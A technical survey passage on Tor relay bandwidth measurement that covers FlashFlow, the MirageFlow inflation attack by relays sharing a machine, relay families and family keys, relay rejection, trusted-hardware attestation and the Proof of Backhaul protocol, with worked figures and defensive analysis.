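Setting *r* to zero would stop the relay from reporting user traffic it didn't carry, but the relay would have to cut off all its users during every test. The table shows this tradeoff for a 1 Gbit/s relay.

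| *r* | User traffic allowed during a test | Highest possible estimate | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 Mbit/s | 1,111 Mbit/s | 1.11 |
| 25% | 250 Mbit/s | 1,333 Mbit/s | 1.33 |
| 50% | 500 Mbit/s | 2,000 Mbit/s | 2 |
| 75% | 750 Mbit/s | 4,000 Mbit/s | 4 |

Traudt and colleagues recommend 25% in Tor proposal 316, so a relay running below a quarter of its capacity doesn't have to slow anyone down. They also tried a stricter setting of 10% on the live network, using a relay with a limit of 250 Mbit/s that was carrying about 50 Mbit/s for users. User traffic fell to 25 Mbit/s during the test and recovered as soon as the test ended.

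### Forged replies

A relay might try to save effort by making up replies instead of decrypting cells, or by sending replies before the cells arrive. To catch this, the measuring machines record each cell they send with probability *p* and compare it with the reply. If a relay forges *k* replies, the chance that none of them is among the recorded ones is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

(The FlashFlow paper prints the exponent as −*k*, which would make the chance greater than 1.)

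The paper suggests checking each cell with a probability *p* of 1 in 100,000. In 30 seconds, a relay running at 1 Gbit/s returns 3.75 billion bytes, or about 7.3 million cells of 514 bytes, so the machines check about 73 of them. The table gives a relay's chance of escaping detection in one measurement.

| Relay's speed | Cells returned | Forges 1% | Forges 10% | Forges all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
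| 1 Gbit/s | 7,296,000 | 48% | 0.07% | practically 0 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 729,600 | 93% | 48% | 0.07% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 72,960 | 99% | 93% | 48% |

At this rate of checking, the test protects well against large forgeries by fast relays but poorly against forgeries by slow ones. The damage is limited because a relay still has to send its forged replies to the measuring machines. It can fake its processing power or download speed this way, but not its upload speed.

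The proposal divides the cells into groups and checks one randomly chosen cell in each. With groups of 125, a 10 Mbit/s relay faces about 584 checks instead of fewer than one. If it forges one cell in every group, its chance of escaping detection is $(124/125)^{584}$, or 0.9%.

Mathewson suggested that the measuring machines check every cell. If they generated the cells from a secret key with a fast pseudorandom function, they could recompute each one when it came back instead of storing it. Traudt (2020) replied in *Proposal 316* that the measuring machines might then become the bottleneck, as they had in prototypes. At a meeting in October 2020, the developers nevertheless listed Mathewson's idea among the easy changes.

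### Why the team must be larger than the relay

If a team sends 500 Mbit/s and gets 500 Mbit/s back, it learns only that the relay can carry at least that much. To find the relay's limit, the team has to exceed it, and the margin has to be wide because long-distance connections don't deliver a steady flow. Traudt and colleagues tried sending between 1.5 and 2.5 times a relay's capacity. The smallest multiple that kept every result above 80% of the actual capacity was 2.25.

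They then added a margin for error. If *m* is this multiple, and estimates may fall short by a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ or overshoot by $\varepsilon_2$, the team reserves

$$f=m\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon_2}{1-\varepsilon_1}$$

times the capacity it expects. With the paper's error limits of 20% and 5%, *f* is 2.95. The paper uses 2.84 when it estimates how long the whole network would take, which is the value for an upper error of 1%.

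The team can't know a relay's capacity beforehand, so it uses the last estimate as its first guess. It accepts a new result only if the result is less than $1+\varepsilon_2$ times the current guess. Otherwise it raises the guess to the new result or twice the old guess, whichever is higher, and measures again. Suppose an operator has upgraded a relay from 100 to 400 Mbit/s, and the relay returns everything it receives up to its capacity.

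| Attempt | Guess (Mbit/s) | Team sends | Result | Accepted if below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 295 | 295 | 105 |
| 2 | 295 | 871 | 400 | 310 |
| 3 | 590 | 1,742 | 400 | 620 |

The second attempt already gives the right answer, but the team can't yet rule out that the relay is faster than measured. For a new relay, the first guess is the 75th percentile of existing relays' capacities, which was 51 Mbit/s in June 2019, so one attempt should be enough for about three-quarters of new relays.

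### Secret times

A relay knows when a test starts, but not when the next one will come. Before each day begins, the bandwidth authorities generate a shared random seed and use it to schedule every relay's tests, one per team, for times that only the authorities know. This is meant to defeat an operator who has a fast connection for only part of the day.

With seven teams, the median reflects the fast connection only if at least four of them test the relay while that connection is available. If the operator has it for half the day, the chance of this is 50%. For a quarter of the day it is 7%, and for a tenth of the day 0.3%. This assumes that the operator can't switch the fast connection on when a test begins.

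Keeping the test times secret also protects honest relays, because an attacker who wanted to lower a rival relay's estimate by flooding it during its tests would have to flood it for most of the day. An attacker also cannot crowd out existing relays by registering thousands of new ones, because the schedule places existing relays first and then adds new ones in order of arrival.

### Accuracy, speed and weights

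To test accuracy, Traudt and colleagues ran a relay in California and measured it from four other sites, in California, Washington, Bangalore and Amsterdam, using every combination of the four. They limited the relay to 10, 250, 500 or 750 Mbit/s, or left it unlimited, in which case it could carry 890 Mbit/s. They repeated each measurement seven times over 24 hours. The estimate was within 11% of the true capacity in 95% of the runs, and all but one estimate fell between 20% below the true capacity and 5% above it.

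These relays were honest, so the results show how well the test works when no relay is trying to cheat. Measuring several relays at once made little difference, although one 393 Mbit/s relay was measured at 307 Mbit/s, or 78% of its capacity.

Traudt and colleagues used Tor's records for July 2019 to estimate how long FlashFlow would take to measure the whole network. On the median day, Tor had 6,419 relays with a combined capacity of 608 Gbit/s. Three measuring machines with 1 Gbit/s each would have needed 599 slots of 30 seconds, or five hours, which is close to the minimum of 576 slots (608 × 2.84/3). TorFlow needed at least two days. With FlashFlow, new relays would have waited a median of 30 seconds and at most 13 minutes to be measured.

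By the same arithmetic, the three machines would need about 11 hours for a network of 1,338 Gbit/s, the combined bandwidth that the *Tor Network Health Dashboard* lists for Tor's relays. A relay much faster than 1 Gbit/s would need a larger team. Every bandwidth authority also needs its own machines. Seven teams would need 21 Gbit/s in total and would occupy each relay for three and a half minutes a day.

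The researchers then compared FlashFlow's weights with TorFlow's in a simulated network of 328 relays, a twentieth of Tor's size, with the traffic of 40,000 users. Their measure of error was

$$\frac12\sum_i\left|W_i-\bar C_i\right|,$$

where $W_i$ is relay *i*'s share of all weight and $\bar C_i$ is its share of all capacity. This is the fraction of the total weight that sits on the wrong relays. In the four-relay example at the start, relay D's false figure produces an error of 42.6%, because D gets 52.6% of the weight and deserves 10%. In the simulation, the error was 29% with TorFlow and 4% with FlashFlow.

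FlashFlow's capacity estimates were less accurate than its weights. It underestimated the network's total capacity by 14%, but because it underestimated most relays by a similar proportion, their shares of that total were still nearly right.

FlashFlow's better weights made the simulated network faster. The median time to download 1 MiB fell by 29%, and the median share of downloads that timed out fell from 5% to zero. Even with 30% more traffic, the network performed better with FlashFlow's weights than it did with TorFlow's at normal load.

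### Fast for half a minute

The bound of 1.33 compares the estimate with the speed a relay can reach for part of a 30-second test. Tor needs an estimate of the speed the relay can sustain all day, which can be much lower. Some hosting companies let a server send at high speed only briefly before slowing it down. On a shared network, a server may also get more than its usual share of bandwidth when other servers are sending little traffic.

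*DiProber* makes this objection, arguing that FlashFlow's guarantee treats capacity as a hard limit, whereas a high peak speed is often cheaper to buy than the same speed around the clock. Suppose a host allows 1 Gbit/s for the first minute and 100 Mbit/s after that. FlashFlow would credit the relay with 1 Gbit/s, ten times what it can sustain, or 13 times if the relay also falsely reported user traffic. With seven teams, the relay would need its full speed for only 0.24% of the day.

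Traudt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. If speeds vary because neighbours come and go, the median of tests by several teams at random times should be close to normal performance. If the host slows the server down within 15 seconds, more than half of the per-second figures will be low, so the median will be low too. They add that TorFlow's downloads were also short. That is a fair reason to prefer FlashFlow to TorFlow, but FlashFlow would still overstate the bandwidth of a server whose host allows full speed for a minute.

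Longer tests would help, but five-minute tests would have taken the three machines about 50 hours to cover the 2019 network, and busy relays would have had to limit their users' traffic for ten times as long. Giving long tests to only a random sample of relays would take less time and disrupt fewer users, but most relays would not get a long test on any given day.

### Two downloads instead of a flood

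In *DiProber*'s own method, an authority starts one test download through a relay, then adds a second while the first is still running. The authority can tell from the two speeds, $m_1$ and $m_2$, whether the relay had spare capacity. This requires neither a team of fast machines nor the relay's report.

Take a relay with 100 Mbit/s whose users want only 40. The first download gets the remaining 60, and when the second joins, each gets 30. If the same relay is full, with 48 users sharing it equally, the first download gets 100/49, or 2.04 Mbit/s, and the second 100/50, or 2. The estimate of capacity is therefore

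$$c=\begin{cases}2m_2+nu & \text{if } m_2=m_1/2,\\ m_2(n+2) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *n* is the number of users the relay should have, given its weight, and *u* is the average bandwidth each one uses. Both cases give 100 Mbit/s here.

In a simulation of 6,037 fully loaded relays, the version of *DiProber* that used all past measurements had average errors below 10% for exits, 18% for guards and 14% for middle relays. TorFlow's original formula was off by 72 to 75%. When users wanted less than the network could carry, *DiProber*'s errors stayed below 25%. But the simulation had no measurement noise, and the method can't reliably tell an idle relay from a full one when noise hides the difference between the two speeds. The method also assumes that *u* is known.

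A relay that recognised these downloads could favour them. In the full relay above, giving each test download 20 Mbit/s instead of 2 would raise the estimate tenfold. *DiProber* calls stealthier testing an open problem. FlashFlow avoids that problem because a relay gains little from recognising a test that requires its full capacity.

### Capacity without service

A relay can pass FlashFlow's test honestly and then refuse to carry users' traffic. Traudt and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to be easy to notice, but leave detection to future work. In their proposal, they suggest running an ordinary connection through the relay before, during and after a test to see whether service drops.

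This gap affects the paper's comparison of FlashFlow's limit of 1.33 with TorFlow's factor of 177. The 177 is a relay's weight divided by the traffic it carried, while the 1.33 is its estimate divided by its capacity. A relay that received an accurate FlashFlow estimate and then carried a hundredth of its proper traffic would have a factor of 100 by the first calculation. FlashFlow's real advantage is that it limits how much a relay can gain from false reports, which TorFlow's formula did not.

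Relays that share a machine remain a problem, as they were in the 2019 flood, and the researchers propose measuring suspected neighbours together.

### Why Tor has not adopted it

FlashFlow became a formal Tor proposal in April 2020. The plan was to start with a few volunteer relays and a single measuring machine, publish the results for study, and only then use them for load balancing. FlashFlow could eventually replace sbws, or it could supply the capacity figure that sbws's formula now takes from the relay.

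Mathewson mainly objected that the tests might help an attacker trace users. A relay running at half its capacity would have to halve its users' traffic for 30 seconds. A website that saw a download slow down for exactly that long might guess which relay was carrying it. He also disliked having relays report their user traffic second by second, since Tor had already decided against publishing much coarser figures.

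In September 2020, Traudt, Johnson and colleagues answered in *Update to Proposal 316* that only trusted coordinators would see the reports and the schedule, and that an attacker who could watch every relay's speed could trace users from natural variations anyway. They offered to test established relays weekly instead of daily. They also suggested dividing the relays into ten groups and having all the relays in a group limit their users' traffic during the same 36 minutes, so that a slowdown would identify only the group.

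*Update to Proposal 316* (Mathewson, 2020) merged the revised text into Tor's specifications that month, but discussion of the design continued. Participants at the October meeting considered having relays report a single total after each test. They also discussed using only about 10% of a relay's bandwidth in most tests and filling it occasionally. This would disturb users less, but only the full tests would prove capacity.

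The practical obstacles were at least as large. Tor was still introducing sbws, one authority at a time, and had no automatic way to check that the network was working properly after each change. The developers feared that if they introduced FlashFlow at the same time, they couldn't tell which system had caused a fault. Relays also had to install new software before FlashFlow could measure them, and it was unclear how to combine its results with those for relays that hadn't upgraded.

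Perry co-wrote Proposal 316, but in *Update to Proposal 316* (2020) he wanted live trials before the whole network upgraded. He noted that the simulator didn't model several relays on one machine, relays short of processing power, or structural imbalances in the network. Worrying graphs after the 2019 speed test remained unexplained, and he wasn't convinced that FlashFlow would improve the slowest downloads.

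Once most bandwidth authorities ran sbws, there was one less reason to delay FlashFlow. But in 2022 Koppen presented onbasca as the basis for future work on load balancing, without mentioning FlashFlow in the announcement. In February 2026, Tor's specification site still listed proposal 316 as a draft, with testing off by default.

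## One machine behind many relays: MirageFlow and relay families

A relay can do well in a FlashFlow test only by carrying the traffic, but the test covers one relay at one moment. Tor lets operators run several relays on the same machine, and many do, because Tor's software makes little use of a processor's extra cores. These relays share a network connection. If FlashFlow tests them at different times, each can use the whole connection during its own test, and the results add up to more than the machine can carry.

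Suppose ten relays share a connection of 1 Gbit/s, and Tor credits each relay with whatever it carried in its test.

| Tests | Result per relay | Total credit | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay at a time | 1,000 Mbit/s | 10,000 Mbit/s | 10 |
| Five pairs | 500 Mbit/s | 5,000 Mbit/s | 5 |
| Two groups of five | 200 Mbit/s | 2,000 Mbit/s | 2 |
| All ten at once | 100 Mbit/s | 1,000 Mbit/s | 1 |

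Each result is accurate, but their total overstates the machine's bandwidth by a factor equal to the number of times the tester measures it separately. To get the total right, the tester needs to test all ten relays at the same time, so that they have to share the connection.

Honest groups can also get too much credit. Suppose each of the ten relays has at some time carried the full 1 Gbit/s for ten seconds and truthfully reports it. Under TorFlow's formula and the earlier load model, the group's total weight settles at √10, or about 3.2, times what the machine should get. It goes no higher because the users of all ten relays compete with every test download. A dishonest operator can remove that limit by neglecting those users whenever a test begins.

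### MirageFlow on a private network

Sendner and colleagues call this attack MirageFlow. In its basic version, a machine gives all its capacity to whichever of its relays is being tested. In another version, relays on slow machines forward their tests to one fast server, so each relay looks fast. Both versions rely on recognising the tests, which is easy with sbws.

The researchers asked the Tor Research Safety Board for permission to try the attack on the live network. The board refused because the attack might disrupt users, so the researchers built a small private network and measured it with sbws. A single malicious relay that neglected user traffic scored about 25 MB/s. With five such relays on one machine, each scored between 31 and 35 MB/s, for a total of 168 MB/s.

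That total is 6.8 times the single relay's score, although sharing should let five relays gain at most a factor of five. The researchers explain that the single relay's score included some unlucky measurements. It may be fairer to compare the total with the 50 MB/s limit they set for relay machines, which gives a factor of about 3.4.

The version with a separate server gained less per relay, because the detour used up bandwidth. Eighteen relays on three slow machines scored about 11 MB/s each and 204 MB/s together, roughly four times the fast server's limit of 50 MB/s. *TorMult* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that used an earlier name for the attack, reported the same main results.

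### Why the gain per relay falls

With one scanner and a handful of relays, tests almost never overlap. The real network has several scanners, each running a few tests at a time, so two relays from a large group will sometimes be tested at the same time and have to share the machine's bandwidth.

To find out how often, Sendner and colleagues analysed 10,440 bandwidth files from May to July 2022. The files record when each test ended but not when it began, so the researchers estimated a typical length of 39 seconds. They then picked random subsets of a real family of 120 relays and counted the overlaps between the relays' tests. In their model, a test that runs alone gets the machine's full capacity and two overlapping tests get half each.

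A simple formula comes close to their results. Let *a* be the average number of tests of one particular relay that overlap with a test of another. In a group of *n* relays, each test then overlaps with an average of $\mu=a(n-1)$ others. If the tests fall at random times and overlapping tests share equally, the group's inflation factor is

$$F(n)=n\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}.$$

The last column of the table uses $a=0.0046$, chosen to fit the published figures.

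| Relays on one machine | Published inflation factor | Share of the maximum gain | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.91 | 99% | 9.80 |
| 20 | 19.16 | 96% | 19.15 |
| 30 | 28.03 | 93% | 28.09 |
| 120 | 92.52 | 77% | 92.41 |

The formula also implies a ceiling of 1/*a*, or about 217, no matter how many relays the operator adds. In a very large group, several relays are always under test, and adding another only takes capacity away from them.

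For 120 relays, the paper reports that 59.17% of tests ran alone, 27.91% in pairs and 0.15% in threes, which leaves almost 13% unexplained. If all the remaining tests ran in threes, the inflation factor would be 92.9, close to the published 92.52, so the 0.15% is probably a mistake and the factor is probably right. The paper's conclusion says that inflation grows almost linearly up to 120 relays, although at that size the factor is nearly a quarter below the maximum. The introduction says that growth is almost linear up to 15 relays, which fits the figures better.

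The model may slightly understate the attack, because it counts even an overlap of less than a second as a full one. But it also leaves out real network overhead, which would reduce the gain.

Sendner and colleagues estimate that ten servers running 109 relays each could have attracted half of Tor's traffic in 2022. Each server would need 100 MB/s, so the attacker would supply 8 Gbit/s of real bandwidth and get credit for another 678 Gbit/s, as much as the whole network advertised. The estimate treats test results as weights, but Tor also multiplies them by the bandwidth each relay reports for itself. The 1,090 new relays would also be easy to notice in a network of about 7,000 if they joined at the same time.

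### What simultaneous measurement costs

Testing ten 1 Gbit/s relays at once takes far more equipment than testing them in turn. With FlashFlow's safety margin of 2.84, a team needs 2.84 Gbit/s to test one such relay, 5.7 Gbit/s for a pair and 28.4 Gbit/s for all ten at once. A team of three machines with 1 Gbit/s each could test one relay with that margin, but not two at once.

Disproving a false claim takes much less traffic. If the team sends the ten relays a total of 3 Gbit/s and gets only 1 Gbit/s back, they don't have 10 Gbit/s between them. The team can therefore start with a small test and add machines only while the relays keep up. It has to rule out a bottleneck on its own side, since that would make unrelated relays appear to share a connection.

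A tester who doesn't suspect any particular relays could measure many at once and hope that hidden partners end up in the same session. The next table estimates the resources needed to do this for a network of 1,338 Gbit/s, Tor's combined bandwidth in December 2026, assuming the tester assigns relays to sessions at random. The last column gives the average factor by which a hidden group of ten could still inflate its bandwidth.

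| Sessions to cover the network | Testing bandwidth | Remaining inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,267 | 3 Gbit/s | 9.96 |
| 100 | 38 Gbit/s | 9.56 |
| 10 | 380 Gbit/s | 6.51 |
| 1 | 3,800 Gbit/s | 1 |

Even with 380 Gbit/s of testing bandwidth, the group would keep about two-thirds of its gain. Random testing is therefore a poor use of bandwidth, and the tester needs some idea of which relays belong together.

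### Choosing which relays to test together

Relays on one machine often have the same IP address, go online at the same time and get similar test results. Sendner and colleagues looked for these signs among relays in Germany and found several families that probably shared machines, the largest with 178 relays. They couldn't tell whether any of the families was malicious, and shared hardware is common among honest operators.

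A careful attacker can avoid such similarities. The researchers added five invented relays, made to look unrelated, to Tor's archived records for May 2023. Sybilhunter, a program that searches those records for relays with similar descriptions, found none of the five.

An attacker has more trouble hiding the shared capacity. When two relays on the same machine are tested at the same time, both should score lower than usual. Sendner and colleagues suggest that the bandwidth authorities record when each test begins, so that they can search past results for such drops. In a group of 120 relays, about 41% of tests overlap, so a pattern would soon appear in the results. In a group of ten, the formula above gives only about 4%, and the authorities' results for a single relay vary so much that one result at half the usual speed would be weak evidence of sharing.

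The authorities could then deliberately retest the suspected relays at the same time. According to Sendner and colleagues, each authority already runs at least four tests in parallel, so it could do this with its existing scanner and without help from other authorities.

### The dispute over FlashFlow

Sendner and colleagues argue that FlashFlow would make MirageFlow easier. A relay always knows when FlashFlow is testing it, so the operator can devote the whole machine to it during the test. A relay may also refuse a second test from the same team on the same day. The researchers conclude that an operator could accept some tests and refuse others until no two relays on the machine were tested at once.

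Their point about recognition is sound for groups, even though a single relay gains little by recognising a test. The argument about refusals is weaker. Each team knows whether it has already tested a relay that day, and if it hasn't, it could count a refusal as a failed test.

Traudt and colleagues had already acknowledged that they expected FlashFlow to test relays on one machine at different times and credit each with the machine's whole capacity. If ten relays sharing 1 Gbit/s also falsified their reports of user traffic, they could together get credit for 13.3 Gbit/s.

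They proposed measuring two relays at the same time if they belong to one family or look like Sybil identities. If a pair shares capacity, the authority links the two and divides the measured capacity among all the relays connected by such links. Ten relays form 45 pairs, but nine tests would be enough here, pairing one relay with each of the others. Each relay would then get 100 Mbit/s. A participant in the Tor Project's *Proposal XXX*, a mailing-list discussion of FlashFlow, also suggested letting relays declare that they share a machine, which would help with honest operators.

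Sendner and colleagues see more promise in judging relays by their user traffic, as PeerFlow does. PeerFlow counts bytes over a whole measurement period, so in effect it measures every relay at once. A 1 Gbit/s connection can send at most 10.8 terabytes a day, whether one relay uses it or ten share it. New relays are the exception, because PeerFlow measures them with a test download. According to Sendner and colleagues, Mitseva and others exploited this test to reach an inflation factor of 9, about twice PeerFlow's intended limit of 4.6.

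### Families by mutual list

The easiest relays to test together are those that their operators have declared as a family, which Tor has allowed since 2004. Clients never put two relays from one family in the same circuit, so an honest operator doesn't see both ends of a user's traffic.

In the original system, each relay publishes a list of the other relays in its family, and two relays count as family only if each lists the other. *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025), a post on the Tor Project's blog, explains why accepting one-sided claims would be dangerous. An attacker's relay could claim to be related to every relay that the attacker didn't run. Because clients don't use two relays from the same family in one circuit, a client that chose this relay would have to complete the circuit with the attacker's other relays.

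Mutual lists for a family of *N* relays need *N*(*N* − 1) entries in total, so the operator with 348 relays in October 2026 would need 120,756. To add one relay, an operator has to change the settings of all the others. In 2020, family lists took up a little over 55% of the relay descriptions that clients download, according to *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)* (Mathewson, 2020). By May 2025 their share had reached about 85%, nickm reports.

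### Family keys

Mathewson proposed replacing the lists with certificates. The operator creates a secret family key and uses it to sign one certificate for each relay's identity, so the family of 348 needs only 348 certificates. Each relay includes its certificate in its published description, which it signs with its own key. Membership requires the consent of both sides, because an outsider can't produce the certificate and the operator can't add a relay that doesn't publish it.

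Tor introduced family keys in test releases of version 0.4.9 in 2025. Older clients don't support the certificates, so operators must also keep the old lists until nearly everyone has upgraded. In the simplest arrangement, every relay holds a copy of the secret key. The Tor Project warns that if the key leaks, an attacker can make a relay falsely appear to belong to the family until the operator replaces the key.

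A valid certificate proves that someone with the family key approved the relay and that the relay accepted. It doesn't prove that the relays share a machine, or even an owner, since two operators could agree to use one key.

A missing family certificate does not show that relays have different operators. An operator can leave ten relays undeclared or give each one a separate family key, and they will look like the relays of ten different people, with every signature still valid. Mathewson accepts this limit in his proposal, stating that declaring a family remains as voluntary as before.

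Tor asks operators to declare their relays. The Tor Project's *Expectations for Relay Operators*, updated in December 2025, also asks them to stay below 10% of consensus weight and 20% of exit capacity.

Testing only declared families together would give operators a reason not to declare, because honest groups on shared machines would lose their excess weight while hidden groups kept theirs. At present, MirageFlow works equally well for a declared family, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the family from the scanners.

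### Eight relays per address

The directory authorities raised the limit on relays per IP address from two to four in early 2023, and then to the current eight on 30 June (announced in Koppen 2023, *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*).

Three groups of operators had asked for the change in the Tor Project's *Increase the amount of allowed relays per IP address to 8*, a ticket that originally proposed 32. They argued that a modern processor can run 128 threads, and that an operator needs many relays to use them all. With two relays per address, the operator needed dozens of addresses, and the price of an address had risen from about €6 in 2013 to more than €50. One of the groups was Artikel10. Sendner and colleagues had used its family of 120 relays to count overlapping tests.

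Koppen called the new limit a stopgap until relays can run on Arti, Tor's new software, which should use multiple processor cores properly. One large relay could then replace many small ones, and honest operators would have less reason to run several relays on one machine.

In the meantime, the higher limit makes MirageFlow cheaper. A server with 109 relays now needs 14 addresses instead of 55, which at €50 each would cost €700 instead of €2,750. But relays that share an address are an obvious starting point for the authorities, since they are likely to share a connection too.

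### Rejecting suspect relays

When Tor's staff find suspicious relays, they can ask the directory authorities to reject them. *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* (gk, 2022) explains that a majority of the authorities must agree to a rejection. If the fault looks like a mistake, such as a missing family declaration, the staff first try to contact the operator, but the Tor Project removes clearly malicious relays without warning.

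Undeclared groups of relays have gone unnoticed for a long time. In September 2021, staff saw new relays that seemed to share an operator but listed no family or contact details. The authorities rejected them, but similar relays kept appearing. In late October, a tip from an anonymous user led to another group, later called KAX17, which had been running for months and perhaps years. gk thinks it is fair to assume that the same operator ran both groups.

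Outsiders can't easily judge these decisions. When a relay operator asked what some rejected relays had done, Georg (2021) declined to give details in *Recent rejection of relays* because of the "ongoing arms race" with attackers. A joint speed test would give the authorities firmer evidence that relays share capacity, but not that their operator means harm.

In *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection*, the most recent study of relay rejection, Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues (2026) examine a different case, relays that Tor rejects for running outdated software. They assume that malicious relays are up to date or lie about their version, so rejecting outdated relays would not remove them.

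The study does show what Tor loses when it rejects honest relays. In April 2024, the authorities excluded 440 outdated relays, and 372 of them (85%) had not returned under the same identity a month later. The researchers also simulated an attacker with 20 guards and 10 exits during the exclusion of December 2021. Clients whose guards disappeared had to choose new ones, and some chose the attacker's. Without the exclusion, the attacker would have needed nine more days to compromise as many clients.

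Those figures are a reason to be careful about rejecting relays merely because they appear to share a machine. The authorities could instead test such relays together and credit the group with the result. An honest operator would then lose only the excess weight, and a dishonest one would gain nothing by adding more relays to the machine.

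## Bandwidth proofs from trusted hardware and challenge traffic

Testing relays individually or together with FlashFlow requires a measuring team that everyone trusts and that has more bandwidth than the relays. Researchers have tried to do without such a team in two ways. Several have run Tor's software in a part of the processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. Others have had a group of strangers with ordinary connections run the test together.

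### What an attestation covers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In Intel's version, SGX, this area is called an enclave. When a program starts in an enclave, the processor computes a hash of the program's contents. It can then sign an attestation, a statement that a program with this hash is running in a genuine enclave. A remote verifier compares the hash with that of the published software.

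In *Enhancing Security and Privacy of Tor's Ecosystem by using Trusted Execution Environments*, Kim, Han and colleagues ran Tor's relay software in this way on real SGX hardware. Their system, SGX-Tor, reduced throughput by 11.9%. They assumed that an attacker may control everything except the processor, including the operating system, the memory and the network card. They excluded bugs in the relay software and attacks that infer secrets from timing.

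### SmarTor's measurers and ParTEETor's relays

*SmarTor* (Greubel, Dmitrienko and Kounev, 2018) proposed replacing Tor's nine directory authorities with a smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain. Untrusted volunteers would measure the relays using software protected by SGX. Greubel and colleagues reported that their prototype's measurements were much more reliable and precise than Tor's.

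SmarTor prevents the measurer from changing the test or inventing a result, but the relay can still favour any test it recognises. The volunteer still controls the measuring machine's internet connection, and could slow that connection down while testing a competitor's relay.

*SmartMeasurer* (2023) argues that SmarTor's contract is expensive to run on the Ethereum blockchain and that too few volunteers may have suitable hardware. In 2020, researchers also showed two attacks, SGAxe and CrossTalk, that extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. *SmartMeasurer* instead picks guards at random to act as measurers, so that tests resemble ordinary circuits. This design needs no trusted hardware, but it relies on few measurers being dishonest.

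*ParTEETor* (King, Hoak and colleagues, 2024) puts the relay's software in a TEE, as SGX-Tor did, but assumes that only some operators will use TEEs. The directory authorities check each TEE relay's attestation when the relay joins and periodically afterwards. Attested relays report their own bandwidth, and nobody scans them. This idea comes from Kim and colleagues, who argued that a relay running unaltered code only needs to report how much traffic it carries.

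This prevents the relay operator from falsifying the report or running altered Tor software that neglects user traffic during a test. But the operator still controls the host machine, which carries every packet to and from the enclave.

Clients could insist on attested relays in some or all of a circuit's three positions. King and colleagues require them in all three to protect against inflated bandwidth. If a random fraction *p* of relays is attested, about $p^3$ of ordinary circuits use only attested relays, which is 0.8% at 20% adoption and 51% at 80%. If fast relays tend to adopt first, 44% adoption covers half the circuits.

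These results come from a simulation of 6,356 relays that used bandwidth figures from Tor's existing scanners. They show how many circuits partial adoption would cover, but not whether attested relays would report their bandwidth accurately.

### An honest counter on an unknown wire

An attested relay can count every byte correctly and still overstate the bandwidth of its internet connection. Suppose the relay's machine has a 100 Mbit/s connection. Its operator runs Tor clients and a second relay on the same machine, and they exchange 1 Gbit/s with the attested relay. The attested relay decrypts and forwards genuine cells, and its counter correctly records 1 Gbit/s, although none of this data leaves the machine.

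Attesting the program at the far end as well wouldn't help, because two unaltered programs can run on the same machine. An attestation identifies the programs but gives no information about the link between them.

Measuring speed also requires a clock. If the enclave takes the time from the operating system, the operator can slow the clock to a tenth of its proper rate for a while, and 100 Mbit/s will look like 1 Gbit/s.

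The counter can also understate a relay's capacity. Like the observed bandwidth that relays report today, it can't exceed what users have demanded, so trusted hardware would not have corrected the underestimates that the 2019 speed test exposed. An attested counter shows only how much traffic the software handled, so demonstrating capacity requires someone outside the operator's control to send enough traffic to fill the connection.

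### Ten small challengers and one fast connection

Sheng, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of Backhaul*, designed such a demonstration for networks that pay people to host wireless access points. The backhaul is the access point's own connection to the internet, and hosts whose pay depends on its speed have a reason to exaggerate it. An ordinary online speed test needs a nearby server at least as fast as the connection and relies on both sides being honest. *Proof of Backhaul* uses several challengers, each slower than the connection, and allows for some of them colluding with the prover.

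1. The verifier picks *n* challengers at random and gives them a start time, a random message and a sending rate.
2. Each challenger signs the message many times with a running number, and fills its packets with the signatures. The prover can't invent these packets, because only the challenger's secret key can produce them.
3. The challengers time their packets to reach the prover's connection together and queue there.
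4. Once the prover has received as many packets as the honest challengers alone would send, it replies. Each challenger gets a hash of its own packets and a combined hash of everyone's. A challenger that sends nothing therefore can't block the test.
5. Each challenger takes the time from its first packet to the reply and subtracts the travel time, which it has estimated beforehand with short "ping" messages. The verifier divides the total data by the median of these times.

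A dishonest challenger can help the prover cheat by sending its packets over a separate fast line, or by giving the prover its secret key so that the prover can make the packets itself. In both cases the packets count towards the total without crossing the connection under test.

The verifier corrects for this by assuming the worst. Suppose *f* of the *n* challengers are dishonest, and each challenger sends *k* packets of *b* bits. The prover needs $(n-f)k$ packets, of which at most $fk$ can avoid the connection. At least $(n-2f)k$ must cross it, so with a capacity of *c* the test lasts at least $(n-2f)kb/c$. The uncorrected result is then at most

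$$c\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f},$$

and the verifier multiplies it by $(n-2f)/(n-f)$ to bring it back to *c* or less. The proof requires that fewer than a third of the challengers are dishonest. If the verifier sets a deadline for reports and counts missing ones as zero, fewer than half is enough.

The verifier can't tell whether anyone cheated, so it always applies the correction, which also counts against honest provers. The table shows the effect on an honest prover's 1 Gbit/s connection, ignoring measurement error.

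| Dishonest challengers allowed for, out of ten | Correction | Credited bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 Mbit/s |
| 1 | 0.889 | 889 Mbit/s |
| 2 | 0.75 | 750 Mbit/s |
| 3 | 0.571 | 571 Mbit/s |

Sheng and colleagues tested the protocol with ten challengers in three locations on different continents. Testing a 1 Gbit/s connection took 100 milliseconds and used 13.75 MB of data. The test measured 921 Mbit/s before correction and credited the prover with 691 Mbit/s. When two challengers helped a prover with 250 Mbit/s of bandwidth cheat, the uncorrected result rose to 331.5 Mbit/s, and the correction reduced it to 249 Mbit/s.

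They also built a live system that anyone with an Ethereum wallet could join as a challenger. In that system, ten tests of 1 Gbit/s connections averaged 901 Mbit/s before correction, an error of 9.9%. The earlier preprint (Sheng, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) has no live results and gives a maximum error of 8%.

Signatures are slow to make, so the challengers prepare them before the test. Random numbers from a secret seed would be faster to generate and just as hard for the prover to guess, but a dishonest challenger could deny having sent its packets, and the prover couldn't prove otherwise. According to Sheng and colleagues' formulas, with random numbers an honest prover facing two dishonest challengers out of ten would be sure of proving only 50% of its bandwidth, instead of 75% with signatures.

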